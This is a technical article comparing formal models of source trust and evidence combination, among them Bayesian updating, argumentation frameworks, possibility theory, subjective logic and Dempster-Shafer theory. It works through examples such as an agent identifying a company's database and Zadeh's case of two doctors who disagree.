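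Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In Olsson's model, suppose a source makes two separate statements that the agent considers each 1% likely. Average trust falls from 0.67 to 0.40. If the source then asserts an unrelated claim, the agent's belief in that claim drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking* describes a mathematical model by Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi that produces a similar pattern across a whole population. In their model, "source filtering" divides people into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including unconnected topics such as climate and taxes. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) presents this as an alternative to explanations based on group identity, since the split can result from how people acquire and evaluate information.

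### The case for using content anyway

An agent that never changes its trust in a source ignores evidence about that source's reliability. If a stranger makes ten statements that the agent already knows to be false, the agent should not give the eleventh the same weight as a statement from anyone else. The simulations with background knowledge support this objection, since the updating agents there did learn something about their sources.

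Speed can matter as well. *Temporal Dynamics* gives the example of a tiger in the forest, where reaching a confident belief quickly may be worth some risk of error. But its authors disagreed about how to interpret their results, and the paper notes that the Brier score would penalise the fast learners more than its own measure did, because the Brier score gives large errors more weight.

Simulations also suggest that agents can find good sources without ever checking the facts. In *the emergent basis of expert trust*, agents could not observe the world and depended entirely on one another, but over repeated interactions they came to defer more to those with greater overall expertise. These agents reinforced whatever had worked for them in earlier interactions, so the result doesn't show that agents following Olsson's rule would also find good sources.

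Most of the damage in the MongoDB example occurred because the agent lost trust in the source over a claim, then used that lowered trust to weigh more reports on the same claim. An agent can avoid this and still learn from content by judging the source on other matters, about which the agent has good independent knowledge, and using the resulting trust to weigh reports on the claim in question. Two stored numbers are enough for that, as long as the claims are unrelated.

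### The patient deceiver

A source can exploit this method by making true, unsurprising statements until the agent trusts it. Suppose the agent gives each statement a probability of 0.95 before the source makes it. In the Bovens-Hartmann model with a = 0.5, each statement multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. The source then asserts a false claim to which the agent gives a probability of 0.01.

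| Unsurprising statements first | Trust before the lie | Belief in the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.93 |

After ten truisms and the lie, the agent's trust in the source is still 0.92. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on assuming that an uninformative source would get such easy statements right only half the time, when anyone can say that Paris is in France. If the agent instead assumes that an uninformative source would say "yes" to a truism 95% of the time, h ÷ a is 1 and the truisms don't raise the agent's trust at all.

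The deceiver can respond with true statements that are harder to guess. These show that the source is well informed, but a well-informed source may still lie when it has something to gain. Neither model allows for a source that is honest until it has a reason to lie, because both treat reliability as fixed. An agent can add this possibility itself. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.50 that the source is reliable, 0.45 that it is guessing and 0.05 that it is a patient deceiver, who will tell the truth for now and later assert the false claim whatever the facts. The truisms soon rule out the guesser, but they can't distinguish the honest source from the deceiver, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favour of honesty. If the source asserts the false claim after ten truisms, the agent's probability for that claim rises from 0.01 to only about 0.10, and a thousand more truisms beforehand would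 hardly change that.

A deceiver can lie from the start and still pass for someone who is merely unreliable, because some of the lies will turn out to be true. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) gives the example of a weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 30% but predicts rain to keep the golf course empty. The forecast will still come true three times in ten. In the paper's simulations, an agent tried to estimate a coin's bias while a liar gave misleading predictions of the tosses. Over longer periods, the agent suffered more from a liar who was unsure of the outcome than from one who knew it, because it trusted the unsure liar for longer. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people.

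Collins and colleagues' last experiment is a small test of whether the first step of the patient strategy works on people. Hearing one expected statement first, rather than nothing, raised belief in the source's next claim by only 0.09 points out of ten (interval −0.33 to 0.51). One truism therefore added little or no measurable credibility, but the experiment did not test a long series.

Allowing for a patient deceiver also makes the agent slower to believe an honest source with surprising news. The source's ten earlier statements can raise the probability of its new claim only from 0.01 to 0.10, whether the claim is true or a lie. The agent would need a second, independent source with an equally good history to raise it to about 0.55.

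## Software agents that weigh arguments by trust: the minimum and the product

An agent needs to keep the reports it receives if it is to reassess them when it learns more about a source. *Changing One's Mind* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, 2011) describes an agent that never forgets a report. It stores each one as an argument, which is a claim together with its supporting premises. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the other's premises.

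Whenever a new argument arrives, the agent recalculates how acceptable every stored argument is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

acceptability of an argument = the smaller of (trust in its source) and (1 − acceptability of its strongest attacker)

If several sources offer the same argument, the agent uses its trust in the most trusted one. Trust here is a grade from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and not the probability that a source is right or informative. The framework is meant for agents that lack the data to estimate either probability.

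### How a belief comes back

Suppose the agent fully trusts the source of argument A: "The setup guide is up to date and names PostgreSQL, so the database is PostgreSQL." A colleague, whom the agent trusts to degree 0.4, offers argument B: "Nobody has edited the guide for three years, so it is out of date." B attacks a premise of A, so A's acceptability falls from 1 to 0.6. The agent then receives argument C: "The edit log shows a change last week." C attacks a premise of B, and its effect depends on how much the agent trusts the log.

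| Trust in C's source | Acceptability of B | Acceptability of A |
|---|---|---|
| C has not arrived | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a fully trusted log, B drops to 0 and A returns to 1, which is called reinstatement. It works because the agent kept A while A was under attack. The agent also keeps B, so if the log later turns out to be forged, the agent can lower its trust in C and B will count again.

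The paper's example is a murder trial. The judge starts with the argument that John is innocent if he did not kill Mary. An eyewitness says that John killed her, a second witness gives John an alibi, and a coroner puts the death at a time that undermines the alibi. The judge fully trusts both witnesses but gives the coroner, who is almost always drunk, a trust score of only 0.3. The alibi therefore falls to 0.7, the eyewitness's argument rises to 0.3 and the argument for innocence ends at 0.7. When the judge learns that the eyewitness had a motive to accuse John and lowers the eyewitness's trust score to 0.2, the argument for innocence rises to 0.8.

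These numbers depend on treating the alibi as an attack on the eyewitness but not the reverse. Under the paper's definition, however, arguments with contradictory conclusions attack each other, and the formula may then have many solutions. The agent picks one by setting each argument's value to the trust in its source, then repeatedly moving it halfway to the value the formula gives. If the two witnesses attack each other, both of their arguments and the argument for innocence settle at 0.5, and the coroner's evidence makes no difference.

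Rahwan and colleagues found in experiments that people only partly regain confidence in an argument after someone refutes the attack on it. da Costa Pereira and colleagues suggest that their framework could explain this, since a defender with a trust of 0.7 restores A only to 0.7. Their formula can't raise an argument above its original value unless the defender also asserts that argument, although they say this could happen whenever the defender is more trusted than the argument's own source.

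### Only the strongest attacker counts

Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, tested this formula and several others against 15 principles. The formula violates one they consider essential, that an attack by any argument with some acceptability should weaken its target. If the agent trusts a web page to degree 0.2, the page's argument stays at 0.2 even when a source with an acceptability of 0.8 contradicts one of its premises. In the table above, a log with a trust of 0.5 also does not weaken B.

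The formula also ignores how many arguments attack a given argument. This helps when someone floods the agent with lies, because no number of sources with a trust of 0.2 can push a fully trusted argument below 0.8. But the same limit applies to honest sources. Suppose ten independent web pages say that the company has moved to MongoDB, and each has a 20% chance of being informative and is otherwise no better than a coin flip. Bayes' rule would raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to about 0.87.

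One alternative that Amgoud and colleagues propose is to divide the trust in an argument's source by 1 plus the total acceptability of its attackers, so that every attack counts. B lowers A to 0.71, and a fully trusted C brings it back to 0.83, which is closer to the partial recovery seen in people. But weak attacks add up, and ten attackers at 0.2 would cut A to 0.33. Also, no single attack can remove more than half of an argument's strength, so B would keep an acceptability of 0.2 even after a fully trusted log had refuted it. Amgoud and colleagues defend this resilience for debates on questions such as capital punishment, which no formal rule can settle, and treat it as optional elsewhere. It seems a poor choice for a question that an edit log can settle.

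Both formulas give each argument a single number, so a grade of 0.2 may mean that the argument's source is weak or that the argument comes from a good source but has been refuted. *Fuzzy Labeling Semantics for Quantitative Argumentation* (2022) instead gives each argument separate degrees of acceptability, rejectability and undecidability.

### Possibility theory: ranks and ratios

The 2011 framework uses possibility theory to turn acceptable arguments into beliefs. The theory grades each situation from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one situation must be graded 1. A claim's possibility is the highest grade among the situations in which it is true. Its necessity, which serves as the degree of belief, is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

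If PostgreSQL has a possibility of 1 and MongoDB 0.1, the agent believes in PostgreSQL to degree 0.9 and in MongoDB to degree 0. If both have a possibility of 1, it believes in neither, which is how the theory represents ignorance. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1.

In *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, Dubois and Prade (1996) compare two ways of revising such grades when the agent learns something for certain. Suppose MySQL is a third candidate, and the agent learns that the database is not PostgreSQL.

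| Database | Before | Minimum-based revision | Product-based revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| MySQL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Minimum-based revision raises the highest grade among the remaining situations to 1 and leaves the other grades unchanged. Product-based revision divides all the remaining grades by the highest, so MySQL stays half as possible as MongoDB. The agent therefore believes in MongoDB to degree 0.8 under minimum-based revision and 0.5 under product-based revision.

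Taking the minimum requires only that the agent can put its grades in order, so grades such as "likely", "doubtful" and "remote" would work as well as numbers. Multiplying grades requires that the ratios between them mean something, for example that one grade is half of another. The letters and numbers that intelligence officers use are only ranks, and nobody has defined a B source as some fraction of an A source, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Even taking the minimum of a letter and a number requires a common scale that ranks, for example, a C source against a 4 claim.

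Most reports are uncertain, and Dubois and Prade distinguish two ways of reading a report graded 0.2. It may be a constraint, meaning the agent should now believe the claim to degree exactly 0.2, or an unreliable observation, which perhaps tells the agent nothing. Suppose the agent believes in PostgreSQL to degree 0.9 and a page graded 0.2 agrees. If the agent treats the page as a constraint, its belief falls to 0.2, even though the page mildly supports it. If the agent treats the page as an unreliable observation, its belief stays at 0.9 under the minimum and rises to 0.92 under the product. The second reading is better for an agent that collects reports from the web.

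Both readings fail badly if the page names MongoDB. With either the minimum or the product, the revised possibilities are 1 for MongoDB and 0.8 for PostgreSQL, so belief in PostgreSQL drops from 0.9 to 0 and belief in MongoDB rises from 0 to 0.2. Any grade above 0 reverses the agent's belief in this way, because the rules give priority to new information. Under Bayes' rule, a page with a 20% chance of being informative would raise the probability of MongoDB only from 0.1 to 0.14.

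The beliefs of an agent that stores arguments are harder to overturn. When the agent chooses between two databases, its belief in one is the acceptability of the best argument for it minus the acceptability of the best argument for the other, or 0 if the difference is negative. If an argument for PostgreSQL has a trust of 0.9 and the MongoDB page has a trust of 0.2, they attack each other and their acceptabilities settle at 0.85 and 0.15. Belief in PostgreSQL then falls only to 0.70, and belief in MongoDB stays at 0. The framework's main formula uses the minimum, which needs only ranks, but this subtraction needs grades whose differences are meaningful.

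Dubois and Prade give another reason to store beliefs separately. Suppose an agent is 0.8 certain that the database is PostgreSQL and 0.6 certain that the company's servers are in Dublin. It combines both beliefs into one ranking of situations, then learns for certain that the database is MongoDB. Every situation with MongoDB had the same low grade, wherever the servers were, so the agent also loses its belief about Dublin. An agent that stored the beliefs separately could drop the one about PostgreSQL and keep the one about Dublin.

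### Trust from content, and acceptance from both

In the 2011 framework, trust comes from outside. da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2015), in *A Computational Model of Trust Based on Message Content and Source*, let the agent derive part of it from how well the source's arguments have held up:

trust from content = highest acceptability + lowest acceptability − 1, or 0 if this is negative

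A source whose best argument is rated 0.9 and whose worst is rated 0.7 gets a value of 0.6. If the worst falls to 0.3, the source gets 0.2, no matter how many good arguments it has offered. The agent then takes the smaller of this value and a grade based on the source's goals and character.

This creates a loop like the one that misled the step-by-step agent in the Bayesian models. Trust limits the acceptability of an argument, and acceptability then determines trust. Suppose a source starts with a trust of 0.8 because of its goals and character, and nobody ever attacks anything it asserts. Its first argument has an acceptability of 0.8, which gives a trust from content of 0.6. If the agent grades each new argument by the updated trust, the next three arguments lower trust to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A source avoids this decline only if it starts with full trust or a more trusted source repeats its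 arguments. As before, the remedy is to judge the source only on what the agent can check independently.

A single trust value also doesn't show why a source was wrong. In *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2014) propose dividing the feedback between the source's competence and its sincerity. For example, an honest colleague who is wrong about databases may still be right about office politics.

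da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2016), in *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, apply the minimum directly to the two judgements about a report:

acceptance of a message = the smaller of (credibility of the claim) and (trust in the source)

If several sources send the same message, the agent keeps the highest result. Trust depends on whether the source's goals fit the agent's and on whether the source seems rational and well-meaning. The agent grades distrust separately, so a complete stranger gets 0 for both trust and distrust. That is a sensible way to represent ignorance. However, the formula then gives every message from a stranger an acceptance of 0, which protects the agent from lies but also prevents it from learning from honest strangers.

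Credibility depends on whether the source or the agent knows more about the subject. If the source is at least as competent as the agent, the agent uses the source's competence as the claim's credibility. If the agent is more competent, credibility can't exceed 1 minus the agent's own competence, unless the agent already believes the claim. The rule is meant to make experts rely more on their own knowledge, but it creates a sudden jump. Suppose a source with a competence of 0.8 makes a claim that is new to the agent. Raising the agent's competence from 0.8 to 0.81 lowers the claim's credibility from 0.8 to at most 0.19.

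The 2016 paper suggests using the acceptance value as the report's weight in a belief revision rule. With the rules that Dubois and Prade describe, a message accepted to degree 0.05 could then displace a belief held to degree 0.9. The minimum would keep belief in the new claim at 0.05, but to protect the old belief, an agent would also need a threshold below which it ignores a message, or a way of weighing the message against its earlier evidence.

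### Two grades as one probability

The paper justifies the minimum by saying that the agent should accept a message to the extent that the claim is credible *and* the source trustworthy. This reasoning holds in possibility theory, where the degree of belief in two claims together always equals the smaller of the two degrees. In probability theory, the probability that both hold depends on how they are related.

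Consider 100 reports, of which 90 come from sound sources and 90 have sound content. If the same ten reports fail on both counts, 90 are sound in both respects. If the failures never coincide, only 80 are. If they are independent, the expected number is 81. For any two probabilities a and b, the chance that both conditions hold lies between these limits:

lowest possible value = a + b − 1, or 0 if this is negative

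highest possible value = the smaller of a and b

If the conditions are independent, the value is the product, a × b. The expression for the lowest value is the same as the 2015 formula for trust from content.

| Source | Content | Lowest | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.192 | 0.20 |

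The minimum is therefore the highest estimate consistent with both grades. The correct value is often between the minimum and the product, because reliable sources tend to provide plausible content. In the US field exercises described earlier, the two grades had the same rank in 87% of reports.

The bottom row uses the forged wording score of 0.96 from a source graded 0.2. Under either rule, the report's grade can't exceed the source's, since a content grade can't be higher than 1. An agent meant to guard against confident lies therefore has no reason to prefer the minimum to the product. The product is slightly stricter, but the difference almost disappears as the liar becomes more confident.

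The choice between the minimum and the product matters more for honest sources that hedge. Suppose a source graded 0.7 offers a claim with a confidence of 0.7, and the agent treats the combined grade as the chance that the report is right. With two possible answers, the minimum multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The product multiplies them by 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, so a cautious statement from a fairly good source makes its own claim very slightly less likely.

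A drawback of the minimum is that it ignores hedging until the source's stated confidence falls below its grade. If the grade is 0.7, a report gets 0.7 whether the source is 70% or 100% confident. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time when it sounds sure and 45% of the time when it hedges, and it does each equally often. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its grade is 0.7. Both the minimum and the product then give its confident reports at most 0.7, although 95% of them are right. This cap limits how much the agent believes a liar, but it also makes the agent underconfident about an honest source that knows when it is right.

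Neither the minimum nor the product is the probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even if its source is unreliable. Suppose an agent already considers PostgreSQL 90% likely, and an unknown page with a trust grade of 0.2 also names it. The agent shouldn't lower its belief to the product, 0.18, or the minimum, 0.2.

### Trust along a chain

Reports often pass through several hands. The agent trusts Ann, Ann trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carla, and Carla says the database is MongoDB. If each link has a trust of 0.9, the minimum gives 0.9 for the whole chain, the product gives 0.729, and the lowest possible value is 0.7. The gap widens as the chain gets longer.

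| Links at 0.9 | Minimum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes trust as passing between connected people "albeit with some reduction". When every link in the chain is equally trusted, the minimum gives no reduction, which amounts to assuming that whenever one link fails, all of them fail. That may be roughly right if everyone in the chain relies on the same document. If people make mistakes independently, the product is more accurate.

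Parsons, Sklar and McBurney, in *Using argumentation to reason with and about trust*, use the minimum in an example about choosing a film, although their system also allows other rules. John wants to know whether to watch *Talk to Her*. Paul, whom John doesn't know, thinks that it is a comedy, and John dislikes comedies. John trusts Mary (0.9), and Mary trusts Jane (0.7). Alice also trusts Jane (0.6), which counts in the system as a reason for Mary to trust Alice's opinion of Paul (0.4). Parsons and colleagues admit that people often find this kind of inference unconvincing at first. Paul is 0.6 sure that the film is a comedy, and John's rule against comedies has a strength of 0.8. The minimum of the six numbers is 0.4, which gives John a moderately strong reason to skip the film. Their product is about 0.07.

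If the agent treated a product of 0.35 as the chance that a ten-link report is right, the report would count against its own claim. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, avoids this by including uncertainty, or "don't know", in every opinion alongside belief and disbelief. The three add up to 1, and the opinion also includes a base rate that serves as the prior probability. To show why uncertainty is needed, Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, contrasts a fair coin with the question of whether there is life on some planet. Someone might give both heads and life a probability of 0.5 but be much less certain of that number for the planet.

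Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, give the standard rule for passing an opinion along a link:

- new belief = belief that the source is trustworthy × the source's belief in the claim
- new disbelief = belief that the source is trustworthy × the source's disbelief in the claim
- new uncertainty = everything else

If Carla is certain of MongoDB, three links at 0.9 leave the agent with a belief of 0.729, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.271. With more links, the opinion approaches complete uncertainty, and the agent falls back on the base rate. The rule is still in use, for example in *PaTAS* (2025), which applies it to trust in neural networks.

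To get a single probability, the agent multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.1 for MongoDB, this gives 0.729 + 0.271 × 0.1, or about 0.76. If the chain is informative with a probability of 0.729 and otherwise produces a coin flip, Bayes' rule gives only 0.41. The subjective-logic calculation gives unlikely claims too high a probability because it doesn't account for the fact that a surprising message is more likely than an ordinary one to come from a broken chain.

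The standard rule disregards an untrustworthy source instead of treating it as a liar. Jøsang's manuscript also lists an "opposite belief favouring" version, which suits a source that reliably lies.

Cerutti and colleagues require that a source's confidence never raise an agent's belief in a claim above the agent's trust in that source. The standard rule meets this condition. A simpler rule they consider also meets it, but if the source is certain that a claim is false, the agent becomes certain too, however little it trusts the source. A liar could get around the limit by denying a true claim instead of asserting a false one, so the limit needs to apply to disbelief as well.

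To compare rules, Cerutti and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents, each with its own chance of answering truthfully. One agent explored the network and estimated how truthful the others were, partly from second-hand opinions. On the expected probability, most of the new rules did about as well as Jøsang's, and one did better. The new rules beat Jøsang's more often on a measure that also compared belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. But that measure treated an opinion with no uncertainty as ideal, so it penalised any rule that left some uncertainty. The new rules also came with a new way of merging opinions, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The untruthful agents gave random opinions, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

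To use such a chain correctly, an agent also has to know what kind of trust each link expresses. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains that subjective logic separates trust in someone's recommendations from trust in their ability to do a task. Every link except the last must express trust in recommendations. Ann may be good at recommending database experts without knowing anything about databases.

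The order in which the agent merges and discounts opinions also affects the result. Suppose the agent trusts Ann to degree 0.5, with the rest uncertain, and Ann passes on opinions from two experts. Each expert has a belief of 0.8 in MongoDB and an uncertainty of 0.2. If the agent merges the two opinions with subjective logic's standard formula and then discounts the result for Ann, its belief is 0.44. If it discounts each opinion first and then merges them, its belief is 0.57, which is more than its trust in Ann. The second calculation treats Ann's two messages as if they had come through independent channels, so a dishonest Ann could push the agent's belief higher by inventing more experts. The agent should therefore merge everything that came through Ann before discounting for her.

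## Two doctors who disagree: Dempster's rule and discounting

Subjective logic gets its "don't know" from an older theory of evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the theory's mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of belief in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls starting from the old idea that people distribute their belief over the possible answers to a question. His theory also lets them give some belief to a group of answers without dividing it within the group.

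### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. After an examination, a doctor gives 0.6 to meningitis, 0.3 to "meningitis or tumour" and 0.1 to all three together, which amounts to "don't know". These shares are masses, and they add up to 1. Two measures follow from them:

- Belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it.
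- Plausibility is the total mass of the sets that leave it possible, or 1 minus the belief in its denial.

Meningitis has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. A tumour has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. This plausibility depends only on the evidence, unlike content plausibility.

Dempster's rule fuses the masses of two independent sources. It pairs every set from one source with every set from the other and multiplies their masses. The product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the pair is a contradiction, and the rule drops it. The total mass of the contradictions is the conflict, K:

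K = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y with no answer in common

fused mass of A = (sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs whose common answers are exactly A) ÷ (1 − K)

Dividing by 1 − K makes the masses add up to 1 again. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, which is convenient for an agent that updates a stored belief.

### Zadeh's case

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1979 memo and again in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986), he recast the theory in terms of database queries, partly to clarify the dispute.

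In Zadeh's case, two doctors examine the same patient. The first gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses as follows:

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
| First doctor: tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumour |

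The conflict is 0.9999. The remaining mass of 0.0001 is all on the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 raises it to 1. The rule makes the tumour certain, although both doctors considered it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given it one chance in a million.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the doctors' numbers are likelihoods, meaning how probable each doctor's findings would be under each disease. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 and the tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01. The first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour remains, whatever the prior probabilities, as long as the tumour's was above zero.

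The zeros cause the problem. If each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the disease they favour and 0.01 to each of the others, Dempster's rule gives the tumour only 0.005.

That figure may be too low, however. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han point out that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule disagree when there is an informative prior. Suppose tumours make up 1% of such cases, the other two diseases are equally common, and each doctor's 0.01 for a tumour already reflects this. Multiplying the two opinions counts the rarity of tumours twice. Counting it once gives a tumour a probability of 0.20. Each doctor's findings count strongly against the other's diagnosis but don't change the probability of a tumour, so their disagreement is a good reason to consider one.

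### Shafer's reply

Shafer accepted the result for perfectly reliable doctors but argued that experts are seldom perfectly reliable. The agent should therefore discount each opinion before fusing it. If a source has reliability r, meaning the chance that it is informative, discounting works like this:

- new mass of each specific set = r × old mass
- new mass of "don't know" = r × old mass of "don't know" + (1 − r)

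With r = 0.99, the first doctor's masses become 0.9801 for meningitis, 0.0099 for a tumour and 0.01 for "don't know". One doctor's "don't know" is compatible with the other's diagnosis, so both diagnoses now keep some mass after combination.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
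| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |

Discounting each doctor by 1% lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015. Marvin Cohen, in a paper written in the mid-1980s and posted online in 2013, finds this sensitivity disturbing. If the agent discounts the first doctor by 1% and the second by 2%, meningitis gets 0.66 and concussion 0.32. These values are correct if the second doctor is twice as likely to be uninformative, but few people could tell a reliability of 0.99 from one of 0.98. With discounts of 29% and 30%, the two diagnoses are almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.40.

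Cohen also objects that Shafer wanted the agent to set each source's reliability as if it had not yet seen the reports. In ordinary reasoning, a sharp conflict between two experts is itself a reason to trust them less. Cohen's proposed system therefore treats reliability as an assumption and revises it when sources conflict.

The arithmetic of Dempster's rule already does part of this. Before the doctors speak, each has a 0.99 chance of being informative. After the rule drops the contradictions, the chance that both are informative is about 0.005, and each doctor's chance has fallen to about 0.50. The rule doesn't carry that lower trust over to the next patient, so an agent that wants to learn from the conflict has to store the revised reliability and use it only for other claims.

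*Credibility Discounting in the Theory of Approximate Reasoning* (Yager, 1990) goes further and sets a report's credibility by how well it fits more trusted evidence. If the agent is certain that the patient has no concussion, the second doctor's diagnosis gets a credibility of 0 and turns into "don't know". This removes the conflict, but if the trusted evidence is wrong, the agent will discard every report that could correct it.

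The argument over Zadeh's case has continued. Nic Wilson, in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993), finds Shafer's answer convincing. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to using discounting as a repair after a bad result appears. Shafer would presumably agree, since he asked for reliabilities that don't depend on the reports. In 2005, Rolf Haenni argued that the fault was in how Zadeh had modelled the case. *DSmT*, a paper promoting a rival theory, replied that Haenni had solved a modified case and left the original unsolved. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) proposes possibility theory instead, but it avoids the conflict by assessing each disease from each doctor's opinion separately and doesn't settle how to merge the opinions.

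Critics have also found cases without Zadeh's symmetry. Dezert and Tchamova describe one in which the second source has no effect, and *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* refers to the rule's "dictatorial power". Suppose the first doctor gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to "meningitis or concussion". The second gives 0.9 to a tumour, 0.05 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.05 to "don't know". Dempster's rule then produces exactly the first doctor's masses.

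The cause is again a zero, because the first doctor assigned no mass to any set that includes a tumour. If the agent discounts that doctor to a reliability of 0.9, the tumour gets 0.47. An agent that stores beliefs should therefore never treat a source as perfectly reliable. Otherwise one forged report through that source could rule out a true claim, and no number of later reports could restore it.

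### Reliability that depends on the answer

A single reliability is sometimes too crude. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, give the example of a mercury thermometer, useful between about −38°C and 356°C and useless outside that range. Contextual discounting gives the source a separate reliability for each possible state of the world, then adds each state to the source's answer with a probability of 1 minus the reliability for that state.

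Suppose a scanning program always identifies PostgreSQL but identifies MongoDB only 60% of the time, and otherwise reports PostgreSQL. Its reliability is 1 if the database is PostgreSQL and 0.6 if it is MongoDB. When it reports PostgreSQL, the database may still be MongoDB, so the discount moves 0.4 of the mass to "don't know" and leaves 0.6 on PostgreSQL. When it reports MongoDB, MongoDB keeps its full mass, because the program never reports MongoDB when the database is PostgreSQL. Ordinary discounting would weaken both reports equally.

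Contextual discounting requires several reliabilities instead of one. Pichon and colleagues offer a method for learning them from cases in which the truth is known. An agent without such cases would have to guess them.

### Other things to do with the conflict

Several researchers kept Dempster's multiplication but changed what happens to the contradictions. The table shows what their rules, and simple averaging, give for Zadeh's case without discounting.

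| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "none of these" |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | None |

Philippe Smets kept the conflict as mass on the empty set. In an open world, where the list of diseases may be incomplete, this mass can mean that the patient has a disease not on the list. The order of the reports still doesn't matter, but the conflict can never shrink. Suppose ten sources report MongoDB and ten report PostgreSQL, each with a reliability of 0.2. The mass on the empty set is then about 0.80, although nobody has suggested a third database. An agent that keeps its beliefs for years would eventually have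 almost all its mass on the empty set.

Yager's rule moves the conflicting weight to "don't know". *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) applies it to a milder version of Zadeh's case, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01, and gets 0.99 on "don't know" and 0.01 on the tumour. That seems sensible when two experts contradict each other, but the rule's result depends on the order of the reports.

Suppose a third doctor agrees with the first. If the third doctor's opinion arrives last, the agent knows almost nothing beforehand, and meningitis gets 0.99. If the opinion of the doctor who favours concussion arrives last, meningitis gets 0 and "don't know" gets 0.98. Dubois and Prade's rule is more informative, since it preserves the conclusion that the patient probably has one of the two favoured diseases. But its result also depends on the order of the opinions, with meningitis getting 0.98 in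 one order and 0 in the other.

An agent using Yager's rule can avoid this by storing the unscaled products and moving the conflict only when it needs an answer. The answer is then almost complete ignorance, even though two of the three doctors agree. Discounting each doctor to a reliability of 0.9 and applying Dempster's rule gives meningitis a belief of 0.905, whatever order the doctors are combined in.

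Averaging gives an intuitive answer to Zadeh's case, but it doesn't raise confidence when independent sources agree. If ten independent doctors each give meningitis 0.8, the average is still 0.8. Averaging also gives the most influence to whoever sends the most reports, so if an attacker sends nine reports for every honest one, the attacker's reports carry nine tenths of the weight.

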